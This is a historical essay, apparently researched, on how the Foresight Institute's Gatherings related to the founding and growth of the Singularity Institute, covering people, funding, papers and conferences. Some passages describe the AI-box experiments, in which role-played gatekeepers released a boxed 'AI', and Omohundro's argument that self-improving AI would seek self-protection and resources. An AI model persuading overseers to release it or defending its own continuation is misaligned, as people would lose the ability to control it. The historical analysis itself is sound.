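He learned little. Most participants seemed to him less well informed than he and some other subscribers to the list were, though some were experts in their own fields. He had also expected bolder ideas. People who claimed to look forward to rapid technical change mostly wanted what he called a "star trekian future", and he met "VERY FEW people actually interested in trying to accelerate the singularity". He got the impression that Foresight would keep concentrating on nanotechnology rather than also looking at other routes to the Singularity,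 which disappointed him. Minsky and Kurzweil had not turned up.

Atkins was judging the members by his own standards, and he might well have seen a cautious view of AI as timid or badly informed. But he had no obvious reason to invent the disagreement. He was about to help found an institute to build a superhuman AI, and if he had met many allies in Palo Alto, he would probably have said so. His account is evidence against the idea that the founders found recruits that weekend, or that they took their enthusiasm for speed from Foresight's members.

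The sponsor, Technanogy, was an investment company backed by Ted Waitt of the computer maker Gateway. Its first project was a very fine aluminium powder for rocket fuel, which Atkins thought could cut the cost of reaching orbit to between $50 and $100 a pound. Hall's notes for a session on space gave the current price as $10,000 a pound. In the meantime, the company was working on Stinger missiles and other conventional weapons. Jurvetson told *Worth* magazine that he had received his first two business plans for nanotechnology companies at "the last retreat" of the Foresight Institute, which he compared to a "brain spa". His remarks appeared in the July and August issue, so he probably meant the May gathering. Nobody left a comparable statement about investment in AI.

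Hanson enjoyed himself but warned that there were too many parallel tracks for his experience to be representative. If 200 people split evenly over a dozen tracks, each session would have fewer than 17. He attended two formal sessions on economics and one on idea futures, so he may have missed every discussion of AI. The same caution applies to Atkins, who could have heard only a fraction of what people said about the Singularity that weekend.

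The format was unpopular with those who wrote about it. Atkins found it chaotic and noisy, and Klemencic complained that the groups could hear one another. Klemencic and Hanson both liked the informal conversations best. Hanson suggested dropping the schedule and letting people wander around one large room full of whiteboards, joining whatever discussions formed. Yudkowsky called this "an excellent idea" and wanted Foresight to try it for at least two hours at its next conference. This is his only surviving comment on the format. A year later, in an exchange with Hanson, he estimated the intelligence of people at Gatherings as "three-sigma", or roughly the top one in 740, but thought that even this was not enough to stop them deceiving themselves.

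Broderick's complaint suggests that people who argued online every day did not necessarily make the effort to see each other, and that a fixed date with a fee in advance gave them a reason to. He spent about ten days near San Francisco and announced his visit on the list several times, but apart from the couple he stayed with, only one local subscriber met him, and another telephoned. At the Gathering he met several more in one weekend.

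Eugene Leitl, who had not attended, thanked Atkins for the report. He thought the fee would have been better spent on books. He also thought Foresight should live up to its name and start analysing risks and planning countermeasures, now that mainstream scientists had accepted nanotechnology. Merkle and Jacobstein had sessions on those subjects, but Leitl could not have known that from Atkins's account.

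### "Coding a Transhuman AI" before the weekend

Yudkowsky went to Palo Alto with a new theory of how to build an AI. Just after midnight on 18 May, the day before the Gathering opened, he announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* to the Extropians list. "The theory of general intelligence has arrived," wrote Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*. The paper was about 180 kilobytes long, or perhaps 30,000 words. He hoped to print it out and "take it to Foresight". He signed the message as a Senior Associate, so he had already joined Foresight, almost a year before its website described him as a Senior Associate.

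Yudkowsky told readers that the incomplete paper was only the beginning, but that the finished sections could stand alone. He added on the Foresight Institute's news site that he might revise it again before the conference and expected to extend it considerably later. Some readers had version 2.2 by October.

The deadline affected when Yudkowsky published and how much he had finished, but it is harder to argue that it changed his ideas. He wrote the paper before he arrived, so nothing he heard in Palo Alto could have influenced that version. He had also released unfinished work before without a meeting to attend. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SITE*, released the first version of the paper when it was "about halfway complete" so that people could use it in Hanson's online discussion of the Singularity, an email debate that served just as well as a deadline.

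Working on this version changed Yudkowsky's plan for the institute, so the timing could still have mattered. If the Gathering made him finish his thinking a few weeks sooner, he may have settled on a small private team before the founding in July instead of after it. But he might have finished by July anyway.

None of the attendees who wrote about the weekend mentioned the paper. The criticism came from the mailing list, and it began while Yudkowsky was away. On the Saturday afternoon, Hal Finney asked about a part of the design that he called the "coding cortex", a module specialised for writing programs as a region of the brain is specialised for vision. Finney doubted that it could make more than small local improvements, which existing software could already make. To do better, the module would have to understand what a program was for, and he thought a fragment of a mind could not do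 that.

Dan Fabulich replied that the rest of the AI would do the understanding and give the module a specification, from which the module would write the program, as a paid programmer does. On the Sunday, Matt Gingell objected that this sounded more like a compiler, which translates a precisely written program into machine instructions. The objection was central to the theory because a seed AI has to improve its own code, and a compiler can't decide what would be an improvement. If the module was only a compiler, Yudkowsky still had to explain where that judgement would come from.

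## The Singularity Institute at Foresight meetings, September 2000 to 2005

The Singularity Institute was six or seven weeks old when Foresight opened its next Gathering in Palo Alto on 8 September 2000. Over the following five years, the institute published its main work on Friendly AI, recruited advisers and a director, moved to California and gained a rich patron, the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel. Nearly everyone involved appeared on a Foresight programme during those years. Most of them could also have met through mailing lists or at another conference, so it is hard to say how much Foresight helped the institute.

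### Sunday, 10 September 2000

The Foresight Institute planned for 150 people that weekend and told members there was "nowhere else to meet the people you need to meet". Ten of them could pay an extra $80 to spend two hours with Vernor Vinge on the Friday afternoon, and the places were all taken four weeks in advance. Vinge was also to open the Sunday session with his views on the Singularity. The last three speakers that afternoon were to be John Smart, who ran the group SingularityWatch, then Yudkowsky, and then Marvin Minsky if he came.

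The Foresight Institute scheduled Thiel for 1:30 and Yudkowsky for 3:45 on the same afternoon. Thiel's talk was about money. PayPal already let people send dollars over the internet, and he wanted to free transactions from other restrictions too, which the organisers thought would help poor countries most. Each speaker had twenty minutes to talk and ten for questions, followed by fifteen minutes of informal conversation, usually at the front of the room, so anyone who stayed all afternoon could have heard and spoken to both men.

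Thiel and Yudkowsky might also have met on the Friday evening, when the organisers gave a dinner for speakers and larger donors. But there is no known account by anyone who heard either talk, and Thiel could have come for his own session and left. He attended at least one Foresight meeting before 2007, if the institute's undated list of past participants is right. There is a little more evidence about Yudkowsky, since this may have been the session that Sabine Atkins remembered.

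If Thiel and Yudkowsky did meet in 2000, the meeting had no visible effect for a long time. The Singularity Institute could not yet offer donors a tax deduction, and Thiel's first known support for it came more than five years later. He could have remembered a talk for that long, but only he or Yudkowsky could confirm that he did.

### From a short paper to *Creating Friendly AI*

Foresight had billed Yudkowsky's September talk as a plan to make machine intelligence happen sooner. That month he interrupted his work on *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write what he expected to be a short companion paper on how to make an AI friendly. The draft he released the following spring was more than twice as long as everything else he had written for the original. He called it an "open commentary" version, which he was circulating "in the community first". The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*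 dates version 0.9 to 18 April 2001, two days before that year's Gathering.

The finished work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), came out on 15 June. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" to mean AI systems that are advanced enough to make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit people and do not harm them. He ruled out any safeguard that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because an AI that kept improving itself would eventually outgrow it. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force. On these assumptions, people are safe only if the AI has the right goals, so its designers have to concentrate on those goals.

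Yudkowsky did not think programmers had to list the right action for every situation. He imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would share their aim and could check the facts to find out which side was safer. Yudkowsky hoped the same would be true of deeper questions. An ideal Friendly AI would act well even if all its programmers had misunderstood what "Friendly" should mean, and if someone later worked out a better philosophy, it would redesign itself to match.

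Sceptics' standard objection to any short definition of friendliness was a story in which someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computers to do so, killing everybody. Yudkowsky answered that the story is frightening only because everyone who hears it can tell that the AI's behaviour is unfriendly. He argued that people make that judgement in some complicated way, and that if an AI fully understood it, the designers might not have to compromise.

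This answer does not resolve Bostrom's 1998 objection, because an AI could understand what people value without valuing it. Yudkowsky was aware of the difficulty, and most of the book is about how to build the AI's goals. For example, he discussed how the AI should treat what its programmers tell it about right and wrong, and how it could detect its own mistakes.

In January 2000, Yudkowsky's plan for the Singularity was to let a sufficiently improved AI decide what to do next. He now wanted its makers to think hard about the goals it would start with, but he was no less keen to build it. In April 2001 he announced on Foresight's website that the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by creating the first AI to surpass humans. He added that his institute was beginning to "evangelize Friendly AI to other AI projects".

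The *Timeline* gives the institute's mission from its founding as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", but that wording comes from the institute's tax returns, and American charities file their returns after the end of the year covered. The founders may not have used the word "Friendly" in July 2000, so the wording doesn't establish an earlier date for the change.

Yudkowsky did not say what made him start the companion paper, and he mentioned no meeting in his preface. The book suggests that the mailing lists prompted it, because it includes a long section of answers to common questions, which he said he had drawn from those "we've often heard on mailing lists over the years". The timing means a Foresight meeting could also have prompted it. Peter Voss and J. Storrs Hall had both proposed sessions in May 2000 on what a superhuman machine would want, and somebody may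 have asked Yudkowsky about it in September.

### Two sets of safety guidelines

The Singularity Institute published its "Guidelines on Friendly AI" at the same time as the book, on 14 or 15 June 2001. Foresight and its sister organisation had been working on nanotechnology guidelines since their Monterey workshop in February 1999. Neil Jacobstein, who drafted them, was due to speak about them on the morning of 10 September 2000, five hours before Yudkowsky's talk. *Yudkowsky*, an old Wikipedia article that survives in a blog copy, calls the AI guidelines "analogous" to Foresight's.

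The resemblance is clearest in the general approach, since in both cases people who wanted the technology wrote safety recommendations for it before anyone could build it. Yudkowsky was a Senior Associate and almost certainly knew of Foresight's version, so he may well have borrowed the idea. Both organisations also asked for comments. Foresight held a workshop and then consulted its members at a weekend meeting, while Yudkowsky circulated several drafts of his book online.

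Yudkowsky could not have borrowed much of the engineering. Merkle's broadcast architecture keeps replicators safe by making them depend on a signal that people can switch off, and Yudkowsky had assumed from the start that people could not control a superhuman AI this way. His guidelines were meant to cover features that AI projects might soon need for "forward compatibility", so that programmers would not discover too late that their design could not support Friendliness.

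In 2002 he tried to show why confinement would fail. He played an AI locked in a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who decided whether to let it out. According to the *Timeline*, the gatekeepers released him in both of that year's experiments, in March and July. The July gatekeeper was David McFadzean, who had managed the Extropians list. Two games between people are weak evidence about a real AI, but they make it harder to be sure that a gatekeeper would refuse to release it.

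The two organisations were closer on politics. In the table of contents of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment (Bill Joy's proposal to give up the most dangerous technologies) and a plus sign beside "selective support". Drexler and Merkle had also rejected relinquishment, and Foresight had written its guidelines partly to forestall worse ones from others. But distrust of government was also common on the Extropians list, so Yudkowsky did not need to learn it from Foresight.

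Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought this was a fundamental error. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that any rules Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable", and objected that the institute had failed to see how much safe AI would depend on the political process. Foresight was by then more willing to talk to politicians. Five days before Hibbard dated his critique, it had scheduled Congressman Brad Sherman to speak on the same day as Yudkowsky.

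*Creating Friendly AI* also carries an endorsement from Drexler, who wrote that the Singularity Institute had "begun to fill in" one of the largest blank spots in the picture of humanity's future. Yudkowsky had suggested in January 2000 that Singularitarians seek Drexler's support. The endorsement is undated, but it describes Drexler as Foresight's chairman, a position he still held in September 2003.

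Drexler thought the subject mattered and that the institute had made a start, but he did not say that the design would work. He also did not say how he had come across the book. He may have talked to Yudkowsky at a Gathering, or Yudkowsky may have emailed him a draft. The endorsement shows that Foresight's most important thinker was willing to lend the young institute his name, but not that he had influenced the book.

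### The Gatherings of 2001 to 2003

Foresight's members spent most of the April 2001 Gathering in small groups. The *Preliminary Program for Foresight Annual Gathering* listed four rounds of discussion in four parallel tracks, with at most ten people in each workgroup. Foresight gave the Singularity Institute an hour after the main sessions, from 5:15 to 6:15 on Saturday 21 April. Members were free to go to dinner by then, so the people who came must have been fairly interested. Smart's SingularityWatch had the same room at ten o'clock on Friday and Saturday nights.

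The presence of a Singularity group at this Gathering is weak evidence of growing concern among Foresight's supporters, though the old Wikipedia article treats it as a sign of that. The schedule that evening also included a poetry reading. Better evidence comes from a few months earlier, when ZDNet reported that Minsky thought robots might soon cause human extinction and was encouraging AI experts to take part in Foresight's work. "CP", presumably Christine Peterson, quoted the article on Foresight's website and told readers that they could take part at the coming Gathering. Bostrom's talk that weekend, on how things could go horribly wrong, is also a better sign of concern.

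In a notice on Foresight's website, Yudkowsky reminded people to attend the session and told them that they could now make tax-deductible donations by cheque, credit card or PayPal. He was openly asking likely donors for money, but no record connects a gift to the meeting. Eleven days after the Gathering ended, KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) gave a much wider public a short introduction to his theory.

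In April 2002 Yudkowsky was to lead a half-hour discussion called "Reaching for a Swifter and Safer Singularity". The Foresight Institute's *Special Interest Group (SIG) Meetings* (2002) described it as a discussion of what people could do immediately, and suggested that "small efforts may have the potential to accomplish tremendous good". Yudkowsky may have written the description himself, because another moderator's description on the same page is in the first person. If so, he now wanted safety as well as speed. Afterwards he and Smart were each to gather a group for dinner near the hotel, and Ray Kurzweil was to lead an open discussion of the Singularity later that night.

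By May 2003 the danger of AI was on Foresight's official agenda. KurzweilAI's list of issues for that month's weekend meeting included "Is AI a potential problem and if so, how do we manage it?" Foresight scheduled Yudkowsky to speak on Sunday morning about the risk from the sudden jump in computing power that nanotechnology would bring. His slot came right after that of Ed Feigenbaum, an AI pioneer, who was to explain why the field is so difficult.

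The organisers did not explain the risk, but they probably reasoned that more computing power would make it easier to create an AI by trial and error, without understanding how it works, but no easier to give it good goals. A sudden jump in computing power could let somebody build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it Friendly. In January 2000 Yudkowsky had feared nanotechnology because of war and had looked to AI for rescue. If so, he now feared nanotechnology partly because it could help somebody build an AI that was not Friendly.

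According to the Wikipedia article, the talk was titled "Foundations of Order" and was well received. That title is not in Foresight's programme. In the article's account, Yudkowsky described self-improving AI as a new source of order in the world, different from biological evolution. Humans, in his view, were a transitional case because evolution had built them but they could design things. An edited transcript was titled "Why We Need Friendly AI". The article is unsigned and seems sympathetic to the institute, so its account of the reception deserves some caution.

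Yudkowsky later credited similar ideas for his change of mind. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he wrote that if he had to choose the moment when his "folly broke", it was when he fully understood the notion of an optimization process, which is roughly anything that steers events towards a narrow range of outcomes. In 2002 he had been writing about how natural selection produced human intelligence, and had noted that natural selection, unlike intelligent beings, cannot look ahead. Natural selection makes intricate things without sharing any human values, and a superhuman AI could do the same. The *Timeline* describes his awakening as the realisation that such an AI would not necessarily follow human morality.

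He credited this step to his own thinking about evolution, not to a conversation at Foresight. The *Timeline* places the whole change between 2000 and 2003, so he may have worked it out shortly before he spoke in Palo Alto. If so, Foresight's members heard the idea early but had little to do with its origin.

### Advisers and a director

The Singularity Institute announced an advisory board on 14 October 2004, according to the Wikipedia article. Its first two members were Bostrom and Peterson, who was by then Foresight's vice president for policy. Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing at Cambridge, joined later that year. All four had some connection with the Gatherings.

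| Adviser | Connection with Foresight's Gatherings | Other connections |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Talk in April 2001 | Extropians list; speaker list of Smart's 2003 conference |
| Christine Peterson | Foresight's co-founder and long its president | Speaker list of Smart's 2003 conference |
| Ray Kurzweil | Scheduled to lead a discussion in April 2002 | KurzweilAI's article on Friendly AI; speaker list of Smart's 2003 conference |
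| Aubrey de Grey | Scheduled to speak in May 2003 | None known before 2004 |

Peterson's appointment is the most direct link between the two organisations. She had opened, or was due to open, the September 2000 Gathering, and could easily have followed the development of Yudkowsky's thinking. But advisers lend their names and sometimes their time, and her seat does not mean that Foresight funded the institute or had a say in its work. De Grey is the adviser Yudkowsky most likely met through Foresight, since they were scheduled to speak on consecutive days, though neither is known to have said that they met that way.

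The conference in the last column is a rival explanation. John Smart's Institute for Accelerating Change held it at Stanford University from 12 to 14 September 2003, the first in an annual series, according to Nanotechnology Now's *Accelerating Change* (2003). Tyler Emerson helped Smart organise it and advertised it on Yudkowsky's SL4 list in *The World's First Singularity Conference* (2003), which named Drexler, Peterson, Bostrom and Kurzweil among the speakers. Six months later Emerson became the Singularity Institute's executive director, and he held that post when it chose its advisers. He could have approached three of the four advisers as people he had already dealt with.

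Emerson's appointment is a useful test of whether the institute recruited through Foresight. On 30 April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director. Two days later Foresight opened the weekend Gathering at which it invited newcomers to say what they were looking for. If the Gatherings were good places for the institute to recruit, it had a good chance to do so then, but the position stayed open for more than ten months.

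Emerson was active on SL4 in the meantime, and on 21 August he posted a press release there for Smart's conference (Emerson 2003, *Technological Acceleration*). So Yudkowsky could have got to know Emerson through his own mailing list, without either of them attending a Foresight meeting. Foresight may still have helped indirectly, because Smart had been speaking and running discussions at the Gatherings since 2000, often alongside Yudkowsky, but nobody involved is known to have described Foresight's role this way.

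In March 2004 the Singularity Institute announced the appointment of Emerson, its second full-time employee. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer, became its part-time advocacy director in April. The institute had no speaker on the Foresight Institute's preliminary programme for its May weekend. Two days after the weekend ended, Emerson sent SL4 a bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004), with items on the new staff, a website campaign and a fundraising challenge, so the Singularity Institute was starting to provide for itself some of what a Gathering offered.

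### The move to California and Thiel's first support

In February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from Atlanta to Silicon Valley. Emerson settled in Sunnyvale and Yudkowsky in Santa Clara, both a short drive from Palo Alto, and Anissimov followed in August to work full time. According to the Wikipedia article, the institute moved because dozens of its donors and supporters lived nearby. Some of them may have been Foresight members, but the article describes the institute as mainly an online organisation and its donors as transhumanists and futurists. Many such people lived in the area for work.

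The move also made Foresight's weekends less important to the institute. While the institute was in Atlanta, a Gathering was a rare chance for staff to meet Californian supporters in person, and attending cost several hundred dollars plus airfare. From 2005, staff could meet them on any evening.

Before Thiel's support, the institute's fundraising was modest. A challenge grant brought in $35,000 between July and October 2004. The next challenge, led by Thiel, ran from 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 and matched donations up to a total of $100,000, as much as Yudkowsky had once thought he needed to start the institute. The *Timeline* treats this challenge as the start of Thiel's significant support but does not give his share of the matching money.

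Thiel could have come into contact with the institute in several ways. He was on Foresight's programme with Yudkowsky in September 2000. His PayPal co-founder Luke Nosek was on the programmes of May 2000 and May 2004, though his subject in 2004 was molecular manufacturing. By late 2005 the institute's staff also lived near Thiel's business contacts and could have approached him without Foresight's help.

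Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a blog post about an event in 2006, gives Emerson much of the credit for the institute's change from a personal venture into a professional organisation since Emerson took over, "culminating in acquiring Peter Thiel as an advisor and patron". The blogger was an outside observer and may not have known how Thiel became involved. On a 2009 panel with Yudkowsky and de Grey, Thiel said it was natural to get on board once he found out about the Singularity, according to The New Atlantis. He is not reported to have said who told him about it.

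## Singularity Summits, blogs and Vision Weekends, 2006 to 2019

Before 2006, the Singularity Institute mostly met potential supporters at events that other people ran. In May 2006 it co-sponsored a public conference, the Singularity Summit, and in November Robin Hanson opened a blog where Yudkowsky was soon writing almost daily. Foresight held no members' weekend that year.

### The Singularity Institute's own conference

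Stanford University's Symbolic Systems Program, which studies the relationship between people and computers, hosted the first Summit at the university on 13 May 2006. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to SL4 in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists the Singularity Institute as one of six co-sponsors, along with Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website. Tyler Emerson dealt with the press and moderated the day with Thiel.

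Emerson had helped John Smart organise the 2003 conference at Stanford, so he had a model for the Summit that did not come from Foresight. A Gathering was expensive, off the record and open only to members. The Summit was free, anyone could reserve a seat, and recordings of the talks are still available.

A year later the Singularity Institute ran the Summit itself, over two days at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. Emerson (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*, set the price at $50, including two lunches, to attract a large audience. He wrote that he had created the Summit because few scientists were aware of the central issues. The institute, now called MIRI, instead credits itself, Kurzweil and Thiel with creating it on its page *Singularity Summit*. Both accounts may be right, since Emerson worked for the institute and Thiel's fund had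 co-sponsored the first event.

Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* for *Reason* magazine, reported that about 600 people attended the 2007 Singularity Summit, three times as many as Foresight usually planned for. In 2009 the Summit moved to New York and drew more than 800 people. A weekend ticket cost $498 (Forbes, 2009), almost exactly what Foresight had charged for a Gathering in 2002.

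### Speakers from Foresight's programmes

Eleven people connected with the first two Summits had earlier been on a Foresight programme.

| Person | An earlier Foresight programme | 2006 Summit | 2007 Summit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | September 1999 | Talk | – |
| Christine Peterson | September 2000 | Talk | Talk |
| Peter Thiel | September 2000 | Moderator | Talk |
| John Smart | September 2000 | Talk | – |
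| Ray Kurzweil | April 2002 | Talk | By video link |
| Nick Bostrom | April 2001 | Talk | – |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | September 2000 | Talk | Talk |
| Steve Jurvetson | May 2000 | Announced, but no talk listed | Talk |
| Peter Voss | May 2000 | – | Talk |
| Neil Jacobstein | September 1999 | – | Talk |
| J. Storrs Hall | May 2000 | – | Talk |

The overlap was six of eleven speakers in 2006 and eight of nineteen in 2007, not counting people who only introduced or moderated. Drexler and Smart took part only in 2006, Voss and Jacobstein only in 2007, and Peterson and Thiel in both years.

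These numbers show that the two organisations drew on the same circle, but they don't show that the Singularity Institute found its speakers through Foresight. Four of the 2006 speakers had also been on the list for Smart's 2003 conference, and Emerson could have invited them again. The overlap with Foresight's founders did not last. MIRI lists no talk by Drexler after 2006 or by Peterson after 2007. By 2010 the speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year.

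Speaking at a Summit did not amount to support for its organiser, the Singularity Institute. When Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed the institute's staff in February 2011, he told them that many impressive people were loosely connected with the institute, for instance as Summit speakers, but that few explicitly endorsed its mission or its ability to carry it out.

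### What the speakers argued in 2007

Some of the arguments at the 2007 Summit had already been made at Foresight's May 2000 Gathering. Hall still rejected fixed rules for machines, and asked his audience to imagine applying the Code of Hammurabi, the ancient Babylonian laws, to the Enron fraud. He wanted programmers to give AI systems something like a conscience, and to publish the source code so that outsiders could inspect it. Hanson had pointed out to him that people already live with "superhuman psychopaths", namely corporations, which Hall thought outside audits helped to restrain. The comparison with audits is useful only if inspectors can tell from the code what an AI will do.

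Yudkowsky had a similar objection to fixed values. He said that if the ancient Greeks had built AI systems with Greek values, those systems would have prevented the later civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

Voss was much more cheerful than in the notes on runaway AI he wrote for May 2000. He now described the work that machines equivalent to 100,000 scientists could do on ageing, and imagined AI assistants helping people make better moral choices. He expected such AI "almost certainly in less than 10 years and quite likely in less than five", but it had not arrived when the ten years ended in September 2017.

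Voss had asked in 2000 what a self-improving AI would want, and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro offered a partial answer. He argued that, whatever its goal, such an AI would come to behave like the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. It would use its resources efficiently, because waste leaves less for the goal. It would protect itself and its goal, because the goal is less likely to be achieved if either disappears. It would also try to acquire more resources and look for new ways to achieve its goal. An AI with a harmless purpose could therefore end up competing with people for resources. Omohundro proposed teaching AI systems human values such as love and compassion, but he was more convincing about the danger than about how to do that.

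Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress was accelerating. He said that the world economy had grown at a steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century, which resembles one of Hanson's objections to Vinge in 1998. Kurzweil replied that such figures ignore how much better products have become. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, or about $7,800 in 2007 money, while a far more powerful iMac cost $1,149. This shows that the figures understate progress, but they would hide an acceleration only if they understated it by more each year.

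### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, was about how human judgement goes wrong and how to correct it. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute supported it, and several people wrote for it. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky used it to continue their old argument over whether a small group could suddenly build a superhuman AI. The following year Yudkowsky's essays moved to a new site, LessWrong, where readers could publish their own posts and vote on other people's.

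Most of these essays, known as the Sequences, were about reasoning, not AI. Yudkowsky hoped that people who learned to think more clearly would also take his arguments about AI seriously. Newcomers could read the essays for free, and the institute could read their replies for months before offering them any work. At a Gathering, by contrast, newcomers had to pay to attend, and the two sides had a weekend to form an opinion of each other.

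In December 2009 Anna Salamon, a researcher at the institute, advertised on LessWrong for "visiting fellows" to live and work with the staff for a few months. According to Karnofsky's notes, the institute gave the fellows room and board and paid some of them $1,500 a month. The programme, which attracted donors as well as possible researchers, cost about $15,000 a month in total, and the staff told him that it had almost paid for itself in donations.

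Michael Vassar and Luke Muehlhauser, the first two of the three people who led the institute between 2009 and 2019, came to it by different routes. Vassar, who became president in 2009, had argued for several years on SL4, one of the older mailing lists. Muehlhauser, by his own account, was writing a blog about atheism when he discovered LessWrong, where he came across the arguments about self-improving AI. He moved to Berkeley in 2011 as a visiting fellow and was executive director by the end of that year.

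In 2013 Nate Soares, a software engineer at Google, worked through the textbooks that the institute recommended to future researchers and reviewed them on LessWrong. He later wrote that he attended his first workshop at the institute that December and received a job offer soon afterwards. He took over from Muehlhauser in 2015. A Gathering might have brought someone into the field in a similar way in 2000, but the institute ran the workshop itself and chose participants for their mathematical ability.

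Foresight plays no part in Muehlhauser's or Soares's own account of how he was recruited. These first-hand accounts are much better evidence than names on a programme.

Another new supporter was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has said that he first came across Yudkowsky's ideas in online essays. According to the staff Karnofsky interviewed, Tallinn spent several days going around the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal. He found none and became a donor. Karnofsky accepted many of the institute's premises but doubted that it had the right team, and pointed to its lack of notable achievements. The staff agreed that they needed to prove themselves and were trying to do so by publishing in academic journals.

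### One patron, two charities

The institute raised between $500,000 and $700,000 in the year before that interview. Thiel gave $250,000 of it, or between 36 and 50 per cent. He was also giving money to Foresight.

In December 2010 Thiel's foundation invited about 200 wealthy people to the Palace of Fine Arts for an evening called "Breakthrough Philanthropy". Eight organisations, including the Foresight Institute and the Singularity Institute, had about five minutes each to describe their goals, according to press reports collected in Foresight's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser*. Others wanted to reverse ageing or build independent cities at sea.

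Thiel's foundation promised to match every dollar that guests gave before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per guest for each organisation. The journalist Wade Roush worked out that this could cost the foundation up to

$$200\times 8\times \$1{,}000=\$1.6\ \text{million}.$$

On that estimate, Foresight and the Singularity Institute could each have received at most $200,000 in matching money, and either may have received far less. The limit applied to each organisation separately, so a guest who had already given $1,000 to Foresight could still have a gift to the Singularity Institute matched. The two charities therefore competed for guests' donations but not for the foundation's money.

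Peterson's appeal for Foresight was about nanotechnology, and she told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that she wanted to get the guests excited about its environmental and medical benefits. Foresight and the Singularity Institute had separate staff, goals and requests for money. The evening shows that Thiel valued both, but not that either had introduced him to the other.

### Unconferences and conferences, 2007 to 2011

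Foresight resumed its members' weekends in November 2007, two years after the previous Gathering. Brad Templeton, an internet entrepreneur, suggested an "unconference", at which participants decide on the sessions. He also arranged for Yahoo to lend its Sunnyvale headquarters, as Peterson acknowledged in *Foresight Vision Weekend Unconference thanks to all* (2007). The free building let Foresight cut the price to $99, according to KurzweilAI's *Foresight Unconference breaks new ground* (2007). Each morning began with invited talks. Participants then planned the afternoon together, as described in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Vision Weekend 2007* (2007), and could add a session by posting it on a wall schedule.

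The Foresight Institute's *2007 Vision Weekend main page* (2007) lists nearly sixty sessions and their convenors. People were evidently still changing the list during the weekend, because one session is marked as moved and another "maybe". That makes the page better evidence of attendance than a programme printed in advance. Three sessions were on AI and two on uploading. Tanya Jones, then Alcor's chief operating officer, convened one on cryonics, which was not on the September 1999 programme.

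Three of the convenors came from the Singularity Institute. Ben Goertzel, its director of research, led a session on AI in virtual worlds, and Michael Anissimov led one called "Technological Armageddon". Yudkowsky's session was about the cognitive biases of people who campaign about the future, a subject close to his writing on Overcoming Bias at the time. In the same hour, Peterson asked another group whether Foresight should promote the benefits of technology or reduce its downsides.

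Omohundro led a session on self-improving AI two months after his talk at the Summit. Goertzel had been at the Summit too. The Summit had once drawn on Foresight's speakers, and by late 2007 Foresight may also have been drawing on the Summit's.

In November 2008 the two organisations and four other groups supported Convergence08, an event in Mountain View. The Foresight Institute's *Nano-Bio-Info-Cogno revolutions to be explored at Convergence08 unconference* (2008) announced debates on synthetic biology, longevity and AI, and named Omohundro, Goertzel and Norvig among the debaters. The podcaster Phil Bowermaster (2017) published interviews that he and a colleague had recorded there with Anissimov and with Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, so both certainly attended.

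The members' weekends then apparently lapsed. The Foresight Institute's *Archived webcast of June 25-26 conference* (2011) links to a library of them that ends in 2008, so there was probably no Vision Weekend at which to recruit Muehlhauser in 2011 or Soares in 2013. Foresight still held conferences. The one in 2010, at which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over lunch, was about how molecular manufacturing and AI might speed each other up. Foresight told prospective visitors that economies had grown by at most 7 per cent a year since the Industrial Revolution, while computing capability had been growing by up to 70 per cent. An economy doubles in about ten years at 7 per cent and in about sixteen months at 70 per cent. The organisers wanted to examine how manufacturing and intellectual work might move to the faster rate. A speaker from the Singularity Institute gave a talk on Friendly AI titled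 "Don't Fear the Singularity, but Be Careful".

The Singularity Institute also helped to sell tickets for Foresight's 25th anniversary conference, held at Google's offices in June 2011. A LessWrong post, *Last day to register for Foresight@Google Mountain View* (2011), offered the institute's supporters $50 off the $300 price with the code "SIAI". The discount is not evidence of a special relationship, because *Foresight@Google* (2011), from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, offered that group's readers the same discount with the code "EFF". Anissimov volunteered at the conference. Afterwards the Foresight Institute mentioned "great connections and synergies" from the weekend, which it said would help nanotechnology, but it gave no names.

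### AI workshops and the revived weekends, 2016 to 2019

In November 2016 Foresight invited the public to an afternoon of debates in San Francisco, with audience voting and a dinner afterwards for speakers and members. One debate was about AI safety and another was partly about existential risks, those that could wipe out humanity or ruin its future. The listed speakers included Omohundro, Voss and Peterson. The Foresight Institute (2016) described Peterson as an adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose advisory board she had joined twelve years earlier, when the organisation still had its old name.

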